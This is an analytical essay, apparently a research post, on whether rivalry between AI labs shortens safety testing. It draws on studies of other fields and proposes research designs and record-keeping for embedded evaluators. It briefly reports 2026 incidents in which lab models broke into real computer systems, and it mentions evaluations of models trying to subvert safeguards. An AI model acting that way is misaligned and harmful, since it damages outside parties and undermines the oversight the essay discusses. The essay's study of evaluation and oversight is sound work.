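OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra 27 days after finding that the model might be "Critical" and 16 days after announcing the August slowdown. OpenAI seems to have become more cautious about training, but Apollo Research reportedly had only about three days to test the model.

Anthropic's releases didn't visibly slow either. In the 37 days after it disclosed its summer pauses, it released new Opus, Sonnet and Haiku models. Those models may already have been nearly finished, and a pause in training mainly affects later releases. The November delay will affect releases only in 2027, although Landymore at one point describes it as delaying the next model's release.

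None of the five usual caution proxies would show these training pauses. A model that is ready six weeks later because of a pause can still have the same release lag and testing window, and its system card may not mention the pause. After the July incidents, Anthropic also paused outside hacking evaluations of unreleased models. That was a cautious decision, because such tests might break into somebody's computer, but it would have temporarily lowered the count of outside tests.

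OpenAI's decision to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra is better evidence about releases, because the model already existed and OpenAI's main rival was about a point away.

### Did closeness stop mattering?

A close rival may have little influence once the danger is obvious, and Anthropic's behaviour in 2026 offers some support for this reading. In February it dropped its promise to stop training if a model's capabilities far outstripped its safety research. According to Semafor, an executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". This is direct testimony that rivals influenced a safety policy. Yet by the end of November Anthropic had delayed its next model without a promise from OpenAI to do the same. Between the two decisions, models at both labs had broken into real systems.

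On the other reading, the labs behaved much as race models predict. The August and September pauses were short and followed incidents, and the labs wanted others to slow down too. According to the staff letter, "intense competitive pressure" prevented any lab from stepping back alone. At a staff meeting in September, Altman raised the idea of a pause coordinated with rivals, according to Siddiqui. On November 30, the day Amodei announced Anthropic's delay, OpenAI called for shared limits on how far AI may surpass people, with safeguards required before each step up (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*).

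A short pause by one lab doesn't contradict these models. In the contest based on Gan's figures, a two-week delay lowers the chance of winning by a little under 0.9 percentage points for a lab that is level with its rival. If the lab has only the prize to lose, the pause is worthwhile when it lowers the risk of catastrophe by more than 1.7 points. If a catastrophe would also do the lab harm equal to ten times the prize, a reduction of 0.08 points is enough. For a six-week delay, the thresholds are about 5.2 and 0.25 points. A lab whose AI models have just broken into other companies could easily believe that a pause meets the lower thresholds, and still train faster than it would without a rival.

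I find the second reading more convincing for the August and September pauses. Anthropic's November delay is harder to explain that way, because it was the longest and didn't follow a specific incident. But race models also predict that a lab with a comfortable lead can be more cautious, and by late October Anthropic had an internal model well ahead of anything it had released. OpenAI's internal scores aren't public, so we don't know whether the race was close when Anthropic delayed or whether Anthropic had a lead that outsiders couldn't see.

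## How studies of other fields isolated the effect of competition

In some other fields, researchers can compare thousands of cases to test whether rivalry or time pressure makes people less careful. Studies of protein scientists, car testers and drug regulators show what is needed to rule out other explanations, though each has a weakness.

### Scientists racing to publish

Structural biologists work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. The first team to publish a shape gets most of the credit, so a team that keeps refining its work risks losing that credit to a rival. *Race to the Bottom* (Hill and Stein, 2025) used this field to test whether competition lowers the quality of research.

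Hill and Stein took their data from the Protein Data Bank, a public archive of solved structures that scores each one for quality. They combined three scores: how much detail the X-ray data show, how well the model fits data that the scientists set aside while building it, and how many of its angles are physically implausible. The archive also records when a team collected its X-ray data and when it deposited the structure, so they could measure speed separately from quality. The recorded time excludes growing the protein crystal, which often takes a long time.

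Competition was harder to measure. Scientists react to the risk that someone else is working on the same protein, but the archive shows only races in which the losing team had deposited its structure before the winner's came out. Hill and Stein therefore predicted how often other papers would cite each structure, using only facts known before the work began, such as the organism and the number of earlier papers about the protein. They call this prediction the protein's potential.

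They then compared proteins near the top of this ranking (the 90th percentile) with proteins near the bottom (the 10th), using 16,215 structures from ordinary university and company labs. The high-potential proteins were 3.8 percentage points more likely to be in a race, up from about 6%. Teams finished the structures of these proteins about two and a half months sooner, and the structures were about 0.7 standard deviations lower in quality.

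Differences in difficulty seem to explain little of the quality gap between important proteins and others. When Hill and Stein controlled for a protein's size, which predicts difficulty well, the gap shrank by only 10%. Most of the gap also remained when they compared structures from the same lead scientist, so it doesn't arise mainly because careless scientists choose famous proteins.

Hill and Stein's best evidence comes from structural genomics groups, publicly funded teams whose job is to solve the structures of a wide variety of proteins. These groups publish papers on only about a fifth of their structures, compared with more than four fifths for other scientists, so they have much less reason to race. If the quality of work on important proteins drops because they are harder to solve, it should drop for these groups too. The table uses Hill and Stein's estimates to compare a low-potential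 protein with a high-potential one.

| | Structural genomics groups | Other scientists | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time from X-ray data to deposit | 1.8 months longer | 2.5 months shorter | 4.3 months |
| Quality, in standard deviations | −0.26 | −0.65 | −0.39 |

Hill and Stein attribute the last column to competition. They consider this estimate conservative because the genomics groups may also race a little. But the estimate is right only if the extra difficulty of important proteins is the same for the genomics groups as for other researchers, and the genomics groups mostly solve smaller, simpler structures.

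Hill and Stein also used whether a protein comes from humans as an instrument for competition. Human proteins are 3.3 percentage points more likely to be in a race and, if anything, slightly simpler. By this method, that much extra competition shortens the work by about two months and lowers quality by about 0.2 standard deviations. The method's weakness is that scientists might hurry on a medically urgent protein even without a rival.

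A plain regression of quality on the recorded races showed almost no effect (0.018 standard deviations), probably because they are a poor measure of the competition that scientists perceived. A leaderboard gap may be an equally poor measure of how close a lab's executives think their rivals are.

Hill and Stein surveyed scientists from several fields and randomly varied how competitive a hypothetical project was. Those who read that the project was very competitive said they would work faster and do fewer quality checks. Random assignment rules out confounders, but people may not do what they say they would.

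The genomics groups also show that time can be a poor measure of care. They took an average of 0.6 years from data to deposit, compared with 1.7 for other scientists, yet their structures were at least as good. They were faster largely because they rarely wrote a paper before depositing. Judging care by days of work would have ranked the two groups in the wrong order, and judging AI labs by the length of their testing windows could easily lead to the same mistake.

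### Garages that pass too many cars

In New York State, private garages test whether cars' emissions controls work, and the state fixes the price of a test. Garages therefore can't compete on price, but they can attract customers by passing cars that should fail. Owners whose car failed were 11% less likely to return to the same garage the next year, and a garage that loses a customer also loses profitable repair work.

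*Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) analysed 28 million tests at 11,423 garages between 2007 and 2010. It compared each garage's pass rate with the number of other garages within 0.2 miles, controlling for the area and for each car's model, age and mileage.

Each additional competitor raised the pass rate by 0.089 percentage points. About 7% of cars failed, so the increase equals roughly one in every 80 failures. Garages had an average of 1.6 competitors, so competition led to about 39,000 extra passes over the four years. The first competitor probably had about three times the average effect. Garages in their first year of testing responded about four times as strongly as established ones, presumably because they had to win customers from scratch.

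A higher pass rate could mean that cars in busy areas are in better condition. To check this, Bennett and colleagues compared cars that the rules treat differently. A mechanic can hide a fault by clearing the car's stored error codes, but this also resets some of its self-checks. Cars from model years 1996 to 2000 can pass with two incomplete checks and newer cars with only one, so clearing the codes works better on older cars. Each competitor raised the pass rate of the older cars by 0.254 points and that of the newer ones by practically nothing. Better maintenance would explain this only if it raised the pass rate of the older cars alone.

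Bennett and colleagues also looked at 442 garages that test only their own organisation's vehicles, such as police cars, and so have no customers to lose. As they expected, having more neighbours didn't raise the pass rate at these garages. But their estimates imply that the rate fell by about 0.8 points per neighbour, whereas an ideal comparison group would show no change. Fleets in busy areas probably differ from other fleets in some other way, so this comparison is weaker than the one between older and newer cars.

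The study's main weakness is that garages choose where to open. Lenient garages might, for example, open in areas where many drivers want leniency. Bennett and colleagues acknowledge that this prevents them from definitively interpreting their results as causal.

### Drugs approved just before a deadline

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has no rival that could approve a drug first, so studies of its deadlines test only one part of the claim about AI labs, that time pressure reduces care.

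Since the early 1990s, the FDA has had to meet deadlines for reviewing new drugs. Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008), in *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems*, found that its approvals then bunched up in the weeks before each deadline. They compared drugs approved in the last two months before their deadline with drugs approved at other times:

| Later problem | How many times higher the odds were | 95% interval |
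|---|---|---|
| Withdrawal for safety reasons | 5.5 | 1.3 to 27.8 |
| Black-box warning, the FDA's most serious kind | 4.4 | 1.2 to 20.5 |
| Manufacturer stops selling at least one form of the drug | 3.3 | 1.5 to 7.5 |

These outcomes don't depend on how long the review took, which is a strength of the design. But withdrawals are rare, so the intervals are very wide and a few misclassified drugs could change the result. FDA staff wrote to the journal that the data contained errors. Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn corrected their data and replied that drugs approved just before a deadline still had more safety problems.

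Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012) again linked approvals just before a deadline to more withdrawals, severe warnings and safety alerts. Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli objected in *Time Enough for Safety* that this analysis left out obvious confounders and that its data, too, contained clear errors. The FDA has an interest in defending its reviews, but the objection could still be right.

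The difficulty of the decision is one plausible confounder. Reviewers may approve clear cases early and use all the available time for doubtful ones. Drugs approved near the deadline would then have more problems later even if nobody had hurried. Comparing them with drugs approved just after the deadline would help, because those were probably hard cases too. A study of AI releases could also mistake the effects of difficulty for those of hurrying if labs spend longest on the models that worry them most.

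*Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* (Cohen, Gurun and Li, 2020) examines informal deadlines. Approvals surge in December, at the ends of months and before national holidays, and drugs approved at those times have more reported adverse effects. A holiday's date doesn't depend on a drug's risk, which makes this a better source of variation, but reviewers can still choose which applications to finish before the holiday. Together, the drug studies make it plausible that time pressure leads to mistakes, but they don't measure how much time pressure a close rival creates.

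### When competition makes companies more careful

Competition can also make companies act sooner to protect their customers. *Competition and patching of security vulnerabilities* (Arora, Forman and colleagues, 2010) compared security flaws shared by different numbers of software companies, which often happens because their products use the same code. It found that competition led companies to release fixes sooner. The effect came both from direct rivals and from companies in other markets that shared the flaw. Companies in other markets probably matter because the first fix shows attackers where the flaw is, which leaves the customers of slower companies exposed.

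Once someone discovers a flaw, a company doesn't choose how many others share it, so this variation is closer to an outside event than a garage's location is. But flaws in widely used code may also be more serious, and companies might fix serious flaws faster regardless of competition. The study also measures quality only by how quickly companies fixed flaws. Quick fixes are usually good for customers, but the study doesn't check whether they worked as well as slow ones.

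A company that fixes flaws quickly may still be careless before release. *Sell First Fix Later* models a software company that can release a product early and repair it afterwards. In the model, the company releases earlier if it is better at repairs, and a larger market gives it more reason to release a product with bugs. An AI lab could likewise respond to competition by testing less before release and fixing jailbreaks within hours, and a study that measured only repairs would make that lab look more careful.

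The result for software may not hold in every market either. *The Impact of Competition Intensity on Software Security* (Jo, 2024) examined security fixes for web browsers, which are free and make money from advertising. An earlier version of the study, covering 2009 to 2018, found faster fixes when fewer companies dominated the market.

Evidence from companies more generally also favours competition. *Are Corporate Misdeeds Deterred by Market Competition?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2023) reports that companies under competitive pressure tend to spend more on safety and have fewer injuries. Companies that misbehaved did worse in their markets afterwards, but the effect was significant only when they faced competitive pressure. This fits the idea that customers punish misconduct when they can buy elsewhere.

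Customer demand probably explains much of the difference between these cases. Competition made garages more lenient because drivers wanted an undeserved pass, whereas it made software companies fix flaws faster because users wanted them fixed. At AI labs, competition could improve testing for the everyday faults that customers notice while weakening testing for severe risks. A study that combined the two kinds of testing might find no effect.

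### What is missing for AI labs

The protein study measured quality independently of speed, but researchers have no comparable measure for AI releases. Testing windows measure only how long a lab tests a model, and system cards show only what the lab publishes. The closest equivalent to the drug study's withdrawals is the number of problems found after release, but that number depends on more than the quality of testing.

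Variation in competition that AI labs don't influence is also scarce. A scientist can't change which species a protein comes from, but a lab's distance from its rivals depends on its own research and release decisions. Even the suspension of Claude Fable 5 may have affected other labs' caution directly, not only through competition.

A comparison group is the hardest thing to find. The equivalent of a structural genomics group would be a public lab that builds models as capable as OpenAI's and doesn't care whether it releases them first. No such lab exists, so researchers would have to use weaker comparisons, such as releases by the same lab under different degrees of competitive pressure.

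The small number of labs makes these problems worse. A new garage in Buffalo has no effect on garages in Brooklyn, so New York State contains thousands of separate local markets. The leading AI labs, however, all compete with one another. If an outside event weakens Anthropic, it also changes the pressure on OpenAI and Google, so researchers can't use those labs to estimate what would have happened without the event.

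Even if the labs didn't affect each other, chance would be hard to rule out with so few of them. Suppose an event affects one of three labs, and that lab then cuts its testing the most. If the event had no effect and each lab was equally likely to make the largest cut, this would still happen a third of the time. With six labs, three of them affected, the three largest cuts would all fall on the affected labs by chance 5% of the time, because there are 20 ways to choose three labs from six. Data on more releases would measure each lab's behaviour more precisely but wouldn't increase the number of labs being compared.

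Comparing individual releases gives more observations, but still far too few. The 11 dated testing windows reported earlier average about 9 days, with a standard deviation $\sigma$ of about 5.5 days. Suppose a researcher divides them into $n_1$ releases under close competition and $n_2$ others. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference at the usual 5% significance level, the true difference must be about

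$$\delta \approx 2.8\,\sigma\sqrt{\frac{1}{n_1}+\frac{1}{n_2}}.$$

With groups of five and six, this is 9.3 days, slightly more than the average window. The study would probably miss the effect even if competition cut testing time in half.

In the protein study, competition shortened the work by about 20%. A 20% cut to a 9-day testing window would be 1.8 days, and a researcher would need about 290 releases to detect a change that small. At their 2026 pace, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would take nearly eight years to produce that many, even if they published a testing window for every one. The number needed is probably higher, because releases from the same lab share managers and policies, so they aren't independent observations.

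## Research designs that could separate the explanations

With so few releases to study, researchers should look for places where the explanations predict different things:

| Explanation | Distinct prediction | What else could produce the same result |
|---|---|---|
| Close competition | Testing windows shrink after a rival's surprise release, even for models with equal capability gains | The rival's release shows that similar models are safe |
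| Release cadence | The decline disappears when researchers compare releases with equal capability gains | A close rival led labs to split up their large releases |
| Process maturity | Windows shrink, but the number of problems found after release doesn't rise | Fewer people look for problems |
| Regulation | Windows change at legal dates, and only at covered labs | An incident around the same date alarms covered labs more than others |
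| Reverse causality | A lab cuts its tests first and closes the gap afterwards | The lab expected the gap to close and cut its tests in advance |

More than one explanation can be right. If the average testing window fell by 10 days overall, but by only 4 days among releases with equal capability gains, the changing mix of releases would account for 6 days of the fall and the other explanations for the remaining 4. Competition may have helped to change the mix, though.

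### What happens after a rival's surprise release

An event study measures what changes just after a dated event. A researcher would list surprise releases, record how much each one narrowed other labs' leads, and check whether those labs then cut short the tests they had planned. This method is valid only if the tests would have lasted as long as usual without the surprise.

DeepSeek released R1 on January 20, 2025. It roughly matched OpenAI's o1 on mathematics and coding tests, and anyone could download it. A week later, the chipmaker Nvidia lost almost $600 billion of its market value in one day, and Altman wrote that OpenAI would "pull up some releases". Competition may have shortened OpenAI's testing before release, but a lab can also bring a release forward by dropping features.

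Altman said on January 17, before R1 came out, that OpenAI would ship o3-mini in about two weeks, so its release 11 days after R1 need not have been a rushed response. The published testing windows don't show a cut after R1. METR had six days with o1-preview before R1 and seven with GPT-4.5 after it. But these figures would be the same if OpenAI had planned to give METR 14 days with GPT-4.5 and halved that after R1.

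Records of planned testing dates would let researchers separate the effect of a rival's release from that of a smaller capability gain. Suppose a lab plans 20 days of tests for a model, a rival releases something on day 10, and the lab stops testing on day 14. If its tests normally overrun by 2 days, the rival's release seems to have shortened testing by 8 days, from an expected 22 to 14. A smaller capability gain can't explain the cut, because the lab was testing the same model before and after the rival's release.

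Planned dates also prevent a less obvious error. Suppose half of a lab's models get 5 days of testing and half get 25, for an average of 15. On a random day, 83% of the models in testing will be 25-day ones, because they spend longer there. The average window among models in testing that day will therefore be about 22 days. A researcher who compared the models in testing on the day of R1's release with all later models would find that the average window fell by nearly 7 days, even if the lab had changed nothing.

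This design is most likely to fail because the event changed more than the gap between labs. DeepSeek published training methods that other labs could copy, and R1's low price put pressure on their prices. A lab might have rushed out a cheap model to compete on price rather than because its lead had shrunk. R1 also narrowed OpenAI's lead in reasoning models but put Anthropic behind, because Anthropic hadn't yet released one. Race models can predict different reactions from a leader and a follower, so the researcher should record each lab's position as well as the size of the gap.

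Labs can also anticipate some releases that look like surprises. DeepSeek had shown a preview of R1 in November 2024, so a lab that took it seriously could have changed its plans before January. A rival may also time its release around a competitor's progress. If a lab hears that a competitor has nearly finished testing and rushes to release first, the competitor's tests will end soon after that release whether or not the competitor hurried. Researchers can check for both problems by looking for changes in the weeks before each release and by using the plans that labs had made before any rumours.

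### Comparing changes at covered and uncovered labs

A difference-in-differences design uses labs that an event didn't affect to estimate what would have happened at the affected labs without the event. The researcher calculates how much the average testing window changed in each group from before the event to after it, then subtracts the unaffected group's change from the affected group's.

In this invented example, a new rule adds 7 days of testing at covered labs. Everything else, including competition, takes away 3 days at all labs. The true effect of the rule is 7 days in every row except that uncovered labs feel it too in one of them:

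| Case | Covered labs | Uncovered labs | Estimated effect of the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing else happens | 10 days, then 14 | 12 days, then 9 | 4 − (−3) = 7 days |
| A security scare adds 5 days at every lab | 10, then 19 | 12, then 14 | 9 − 2 = 7 days |
| The scare adds 5 days at covered labs and 1 at the others | 10, then 19 | 12, then 10 | 9 − (−2) = 11 days |
| Uncovered labs follow the rule too | 10, then 14 | 12, then 16 | 4 − 4 = 0 days |
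| Covered labs add 5 of the 7 days before the rule starts | 15, then 14 | 12, then 9 | −1 − (−3) = 2 days |

The method assumes that without the rule, testing time would have changed by the same amount at covered and uncovered labs. A scare that adds 5 days of testing at every lab therefore doesn't bias the estimate, but one that adds more days at the covered labs makes the rule's effect look larger than it was. This could easily happen if the covered labs had the models that were best at hacking. If the uncovered labs copy the rule, the comparison no longer shows its effect, even though every lab now tests for longer.

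Early compliance is probably the most likely reason a test based on the EU Code would fail, because labs helped shape the Code for months. A researcher could use a baseline from before drafting began in autumn 2024, but the earlier table of testing windows has only one entry from that time. An earlier baseline would also allow more time for other things to change between the two measurements.

The comparison doesn't explain the 3-day fall at the uncovered labs, and competition might account for all of it or none. To study competition directly, the researcher would have to compare labs that suddenly gained a close rival with labs that didn't.

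### Comparing each lab with itself

Anthropic and Google may have different testing habits for reasons that go back years. A panel study follows several labs over time and removes these fixed differences. If $T_{it}$ is the testing window for a release by lab $i$ in month $t$, a simple version is

$$T_{it} = \alpha_i + \lambda_t + \beta k_{it} + \gamma g_{it} + u_{it}.$$

Here $\alpha_i$ stands for the lab's usual habits and $\lambda_t$ for anything that affects all labs equally that month, such as a security scare. The term $k_{it}$ is how close a rival was when testing began, $g_{it}$ is the model's capability gain, and $u_{it}$ is everything else. The researcher wants to estimate $\beta$, which is negative if labs test for less time when a rival is close.

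The regression is hard to interpret when there are only two leading labs. Suppose A and B are 6 points apart in March and 1 point apart in June. Each is the other's nearest rival, so closeness has the same value for both labs in each month, and the regression can't distinguish a closer race from anything else that affected both labs in June. A third lab helps if its distance from its nearest rival stays the same, but the result then depends on how that one lab happened to behave.

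Researchers can also compare product lines within a lab, which may be level with a rival in coding and far ahead in voice. If the lab shortens tests of its coding models but not of the voice models it releases in the same month, a general shortage of staff or a new head of safety probably isn't the reason. This comparison assumes that only competition changed differently for the two products. The assumption would fail if automated tests for coding models improved, or if the lab moved testers from coding to voice.

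Comparing a lab with itself over time doesn't rule out reverse causality. The researcher should therefore measure the gap between the lab's internal models and its rivals' before testing begins, and check whether the tests or the gap changed first. The lab's own forecasts of its rivals' progress would help show whether it cut its tests in anticipation of that progress.

### Power failures and chip delays as instruments

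A power failure at a rival's data centre might serve as an instrument, because it changes the gap between the two labs and has little other effect on a lab's caution. The researcher would measure how much the failure changed the gap, then how much it changed the lab's testing windows, and divide the second figure by the first.

Suppose a follower loses power for several weeks, the leader's lead grows by 4 points, and the leader then tests its models for 2 days longer than it otherwise would. The estimated effect is half a day of testing per point. If the leader loses power instead, the follower catches up, and the follower's tests should get shorter if competition matters.

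The first difficulty is that the leader has to know about the failure. If the follower keeps it secret, the real gap widens but the leader has no reason to slow down. Some power failures become public, as in 2026, but a researcher would still need to know when rivals heard about them.

Most failures are also too short to change the gap much. At Anthropic's recent pace, losing two weeks would set it back 1.1 points on its own index. Changes this small are hard to measure, and dividing the response by them magnifies the error. If the gap widened by between 0.2 and 2 points, a 2-day response could work out to anywhere from 1 to 10 days per point.

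Chip delays last longer, but they often affect several labs at once because the labs share suppliers. A lab short of chips may run its automated tests more slowly. Or a lab may receive chips that its rival couldn't use yet, which would make its tests faster. In both cases the delay affects testing time directly, so the estimate is wrong.

A rival's safety pause would be a poor instrument for competitive pressure. When Anthropic delayed its next model in November 2026, it eased the pressure on OpenAI, but it also showed OpenAI that another leading lab considered the danger serious. If OpenAI had then tested for longer, a researcher couldn't tell whether the reason was the reduced pressure or the evidence of danger.

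### Outcomes that competition shouldn't affect

A placebo outcome is one that competition shouldn't affect but another proposed cause should. One could be the time a lab takes to rerun its standard tests on a model it has already released. No launch depends on the result, so a close rival gives the lab little reason to hurry, but better tools would still speed up the rerun.

Suppose a lab's testing windows for new models fell from 20 days to 8, and reruns fell from 10 days to 4. Both fell by 60%, so better tools could explain the whole decline in testing windows. If reruns had still taken 10 days, better tools would explain little of that decline.

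This comparison assumes that competition doesn't affect how long reruns take. That may not be true if the same people do the reruns and test the flagship, because a lab in a close race might take them off reruns to finish the flagship's tests. Reruns would then take more days, hiding any improvement in the tools. Recording hours of work as well as days would reveal the problem.

Researchers can use placebo dates in the same way, by repeating the event study for days when no rival released anything surprising. If testing windows also shrink after those days, the study has probably picked up a general trend.

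### Getting answers from a handful of labs

The leading labs respond to each other, which distorts comparisons between them. Suppose a rival's surprise release directly leads lab A to cut its tests by 2 days. Lab B has no direct reason to react, but each lab copies half of the other's cut. A ends up cutting 2.7 days and B cuts 1.3. Comparing the two labs would put the effect at 1.3 days, which is less than the direct effect of 2 days and far less than the two labs' combined cut of 4 days.

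Counting events is safer than counting labs. If R1 led OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all to cut their tests, that is one piece of evidence, not three, because the labs were reacting to the same release and perhaps to each other.

A permutation test can then show how easily chance could produce the result. Suppose researchers study six surprise releases and compare the time spent on tests with the time the tests would normally have taken. The average differences, in days, are −6, −5, −4, −3, −2 and +1. If the surprises had no effect, each difference would have been equally likely to be positive or negative, which gives 64 possible combinations of signs. Only two of them have an average at least as low as the observed one, so the probability of such a low average by chance is 3.1%. It is 6.3% if the researchers also count equally large increases.

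This test assumes no particular distribution for the data, but it requires independent events, so two rival launches in the same week shouldn't count as two. With only four events, a cut in labs' testing after every one would still occur by chance one time in 16. Getting below 5% takes at least five events, even in a one-sided test that looks only for cuts.

Many testing windows are also unpublished, but researchers can calculate bounds to see how much the missing data could matter. Suppose the 10 releases before an event had an average window of 12 days. Of the 10 releases after it, 6 have published windows, which average 8 days. If each of the other 4 had a window of 0 to 30 days, the average for all 10 is between 4.8 and 16.8 days. The average window may therefore have fallen by as much as 7.2 days or risen by as much as 4.8.

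A stronger assumption narrows the range. If the unpublished windows were on average no longer than the published ones, the true average was at most 8 days, which means it fell by at least 4 days. That assumption seems reasonable because a lab has more reason to publish a long test than a short one, but some evaluators keep dates secret for other reasons. Calculating the bounds shows that the conclusion depends on this assumption.

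The same approach works for the comparison of changes. If testing windows in the two groups have drifted apart by up to 4 days in ordinary periods, an estimated effect of 7 days means the true effect could be anywhere from 3 to 11 days.

Researchers should choose their measures before they see the results. With five caution proxies, three measures of the gap and four time windows after each event, they could run 60 different analyses. If competition had no effect, about three would still look significant at the usual 5% level. In a public plan, researchers should name one main analysis, define which releases count as surprises, and specify which result would count against the claim. They can't do this properly for R1, because everyone already knows what happened next, but they could publish a plan before the next surprise.

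### The minimum record for each release

Most of these designs need dates and reasons that labs don't publish. The record for each release should contain at least the following:

| Entry | What to write down | What it helps to separate |
|---|---|---|
| Date ready internally | The first day on which staff outside the model's own team could use it | A real lead from one that depends on release dates |
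| Test start and end | Planned and actual dates for every team, with hours worked and chips used | Cuts to planned tests from faster tools |
| Version tested | The exact checkpoint, its safeguards and the software around it | Tests of the released model from tests of an earlier one |
| Capability change | The gain since the last fully tested model, in general and in hacking and biology | Less care from smaller releases |
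| Reasons for delay | Every change to the planned date, earlier or later, with the reason recorded that day | Safety delays from technical, commercial and government ones |
| Problems found later | Serious faults found within 90 days, with the number of users and the effort spent looking | Efficient tests from inadequate ones |

Recording which version of a model was tested used to be easier. Apollo Research notes that until recently, outside evaluators often tested the final checkpoint shortly before release. Evaluators who work inside a lab may test many checkpoints over several months, so researchers can learn little from a record that testing began in March unless it also shows which checkpoints resembled the released model.

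Irene Solaiman, the policy chief of Hugging Face, pointed out that a weaker model could outperform a stronger one if it had a better harness, the software that lets a model act as an agent (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026). If a lab improves the harness and the model at the same time, a test of the model alone will understate the capability gain.

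In a record of changes to release dates, the stated reasons are the hardest part to trust. A lab looks better if it says a delay was for more safety tests than if it says the model was disappointing, and both may be partly true. Reasons written down on the day are less likely to be shaped by later events, but someone independent should still compare them with what staff did during the delay. The record must also include reasons for moving a release earlier, since the claim about competition concerns those decisions.

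At their 2026 pace of releases, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would each need to complete only about one record a month.

### What embedded evaluators could supply

Embedded evaluators might be able to keep this record. In October 2026, Anthropic began giving a six-member METR team what Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) calls "employee-like access". EconoTimes reports that the team's access is similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams.

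METR could probably see most of the information needed for a record of release dates at Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny, METR conducted about fifteen interviews with staff and reviewed internal data on test scores, training compute, headcount and AI use to study how fast Anthropic's research was accelerating. The study took the equivalent of two and a half full-time people eleven weeks, and a record of release dates would take much less work. METR could find out when a model was ready and how much it had improved, then ask the people involved why its release date had changed.

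Publishing the answers would be harder. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can require redactions within agreed categories, and it decides what belongs in them. Anthropic describes information about computing power and training as commercially sensitive. The date a model was ready internally might well count too, because rivals could use it to estimate how fast Anthropic develops models.

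Anthropic had even broader rights over METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), where it could redact anything that wasn't already public. METR could reveal whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether the missing information mattered to METR's findings. This helps readers judge a conclusion about risk, but it doesn't help a researcher who needs a redacted date.

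METR also has its own reasons for secrecy. Its policy, described in *How we protect confidential information* (2026), puts evaluation timelines for unreleased models in its most restricted category. Only the researchers directly involved know them, and they refer to the models by codename. But the need for secrecy should mostly end when a model is released, and METR has confirmed some of its access dates after release, including those for GPT-5.

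The arrangements at OpenAI are narrower. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four assessors, and none of their published scopes includes the timing of releases. The details below come from that announcement, Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* and the terms that Mowshowitz quotes:

| Assessor at OpenAI | What it will study | What it could add to the record | Main limit |
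|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert safeguards (six people, four months) | Versions tested, test results and flagged behaviour | A dispute over how much it can see |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Checkpoints from that run and problems that earlier tests missed | One training run |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's alignment tests (six weeks from early December) | Which tests OpenAI ran, and how good they were | No published results on internal-only models |
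| Goodfire | Training runs, by analysing the inside of models | Problems found during training | Mainly advises OpenAI's own researchers |

These assessors could help establish which versions were tested and how well, but they would struggle to find out why OpenAI moved a release date. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, the founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, said that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. If managers shortened a test because a rival was about to release a model, they might well have discussed it on Slack.

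Apollo may talk freely only with employees OpenAI has approved in advance, although it can ask to speak to others. It also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If an engineer said that the testers lost a week of testing because of a launch by Google, Apollo would therefore need OpenAI's confirmation or a document with the dates. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may report that and explain how it limited its conclusions.

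Even the agreed scope is in dispute. Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, said in December that OpenAI had reduced it to "one part of one model's training". *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, called this a mischaracterisation of the initial access. The two sides were still negotiating, so Apollo may yet get more access, but records of one training run can't show how testing changes from release to release.

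OpenAI decides whether to grant Transluce's requests for more access, but Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused, which makes the gaps in its access easier to see. Transluce will also give its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. A committee like this could hold a full release record that the public never sees. Transluce can't publish results about internal-only models, so the public version would omit any model that OpenAI tested and then withheld. Leaving out the most cautious decisions would make OpenAI look less careful than it was.

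Ajeya Cotra, who worked on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident, wants evaluators to publish as much of their underlying evidence as they can, so that readers don't have to rely on the evaluators' judgment. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) also argues that companies' current safety claims are mostly too vague to check. An evaluator's statement that testing was "adequate" would be of little use for measuring the effect of competition. A list of dates would be more useful, because researchers could easily check it and reanalyse it in ways the evaluator hadn't thought of.

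Complete records from Anthropic and OpenAI would still cover only two labs. A panel study needs data on several labs over the same period. METR examined four labs over the same four weeks for its risk report in early 2026, though it avoided comparing them. Amodei wants a law that would require embedded evaluators, among other things, which could extend the record to labs that wouldn't volunteer.

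Evaluators could get around the secrecy by doing the analysis themselves and publishing only the result. METR works with both Anthropic and OpenAI, so it could in principle check whether each lab cut its planned tests after the other's releases, without revealing any dates. But METR's rules restrict information about unreleased models to small teams. Both labs would have to agree to let somebody combine the records, perhaps after the models were public.

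The evaluators also started work at both labs only in the months after the July incidents, while the labs were slowing some of their training and promising more outside scrutiny. Their presence may make the labs more careful, so records that begin in autumn 2026 can't show how the labs behaved before the evaluators arrived. To learn that, evaluators would have to reconstruct earlier plans from old calendars, messages and test logs, which neither lab has publicly agreed to open for this purpose.
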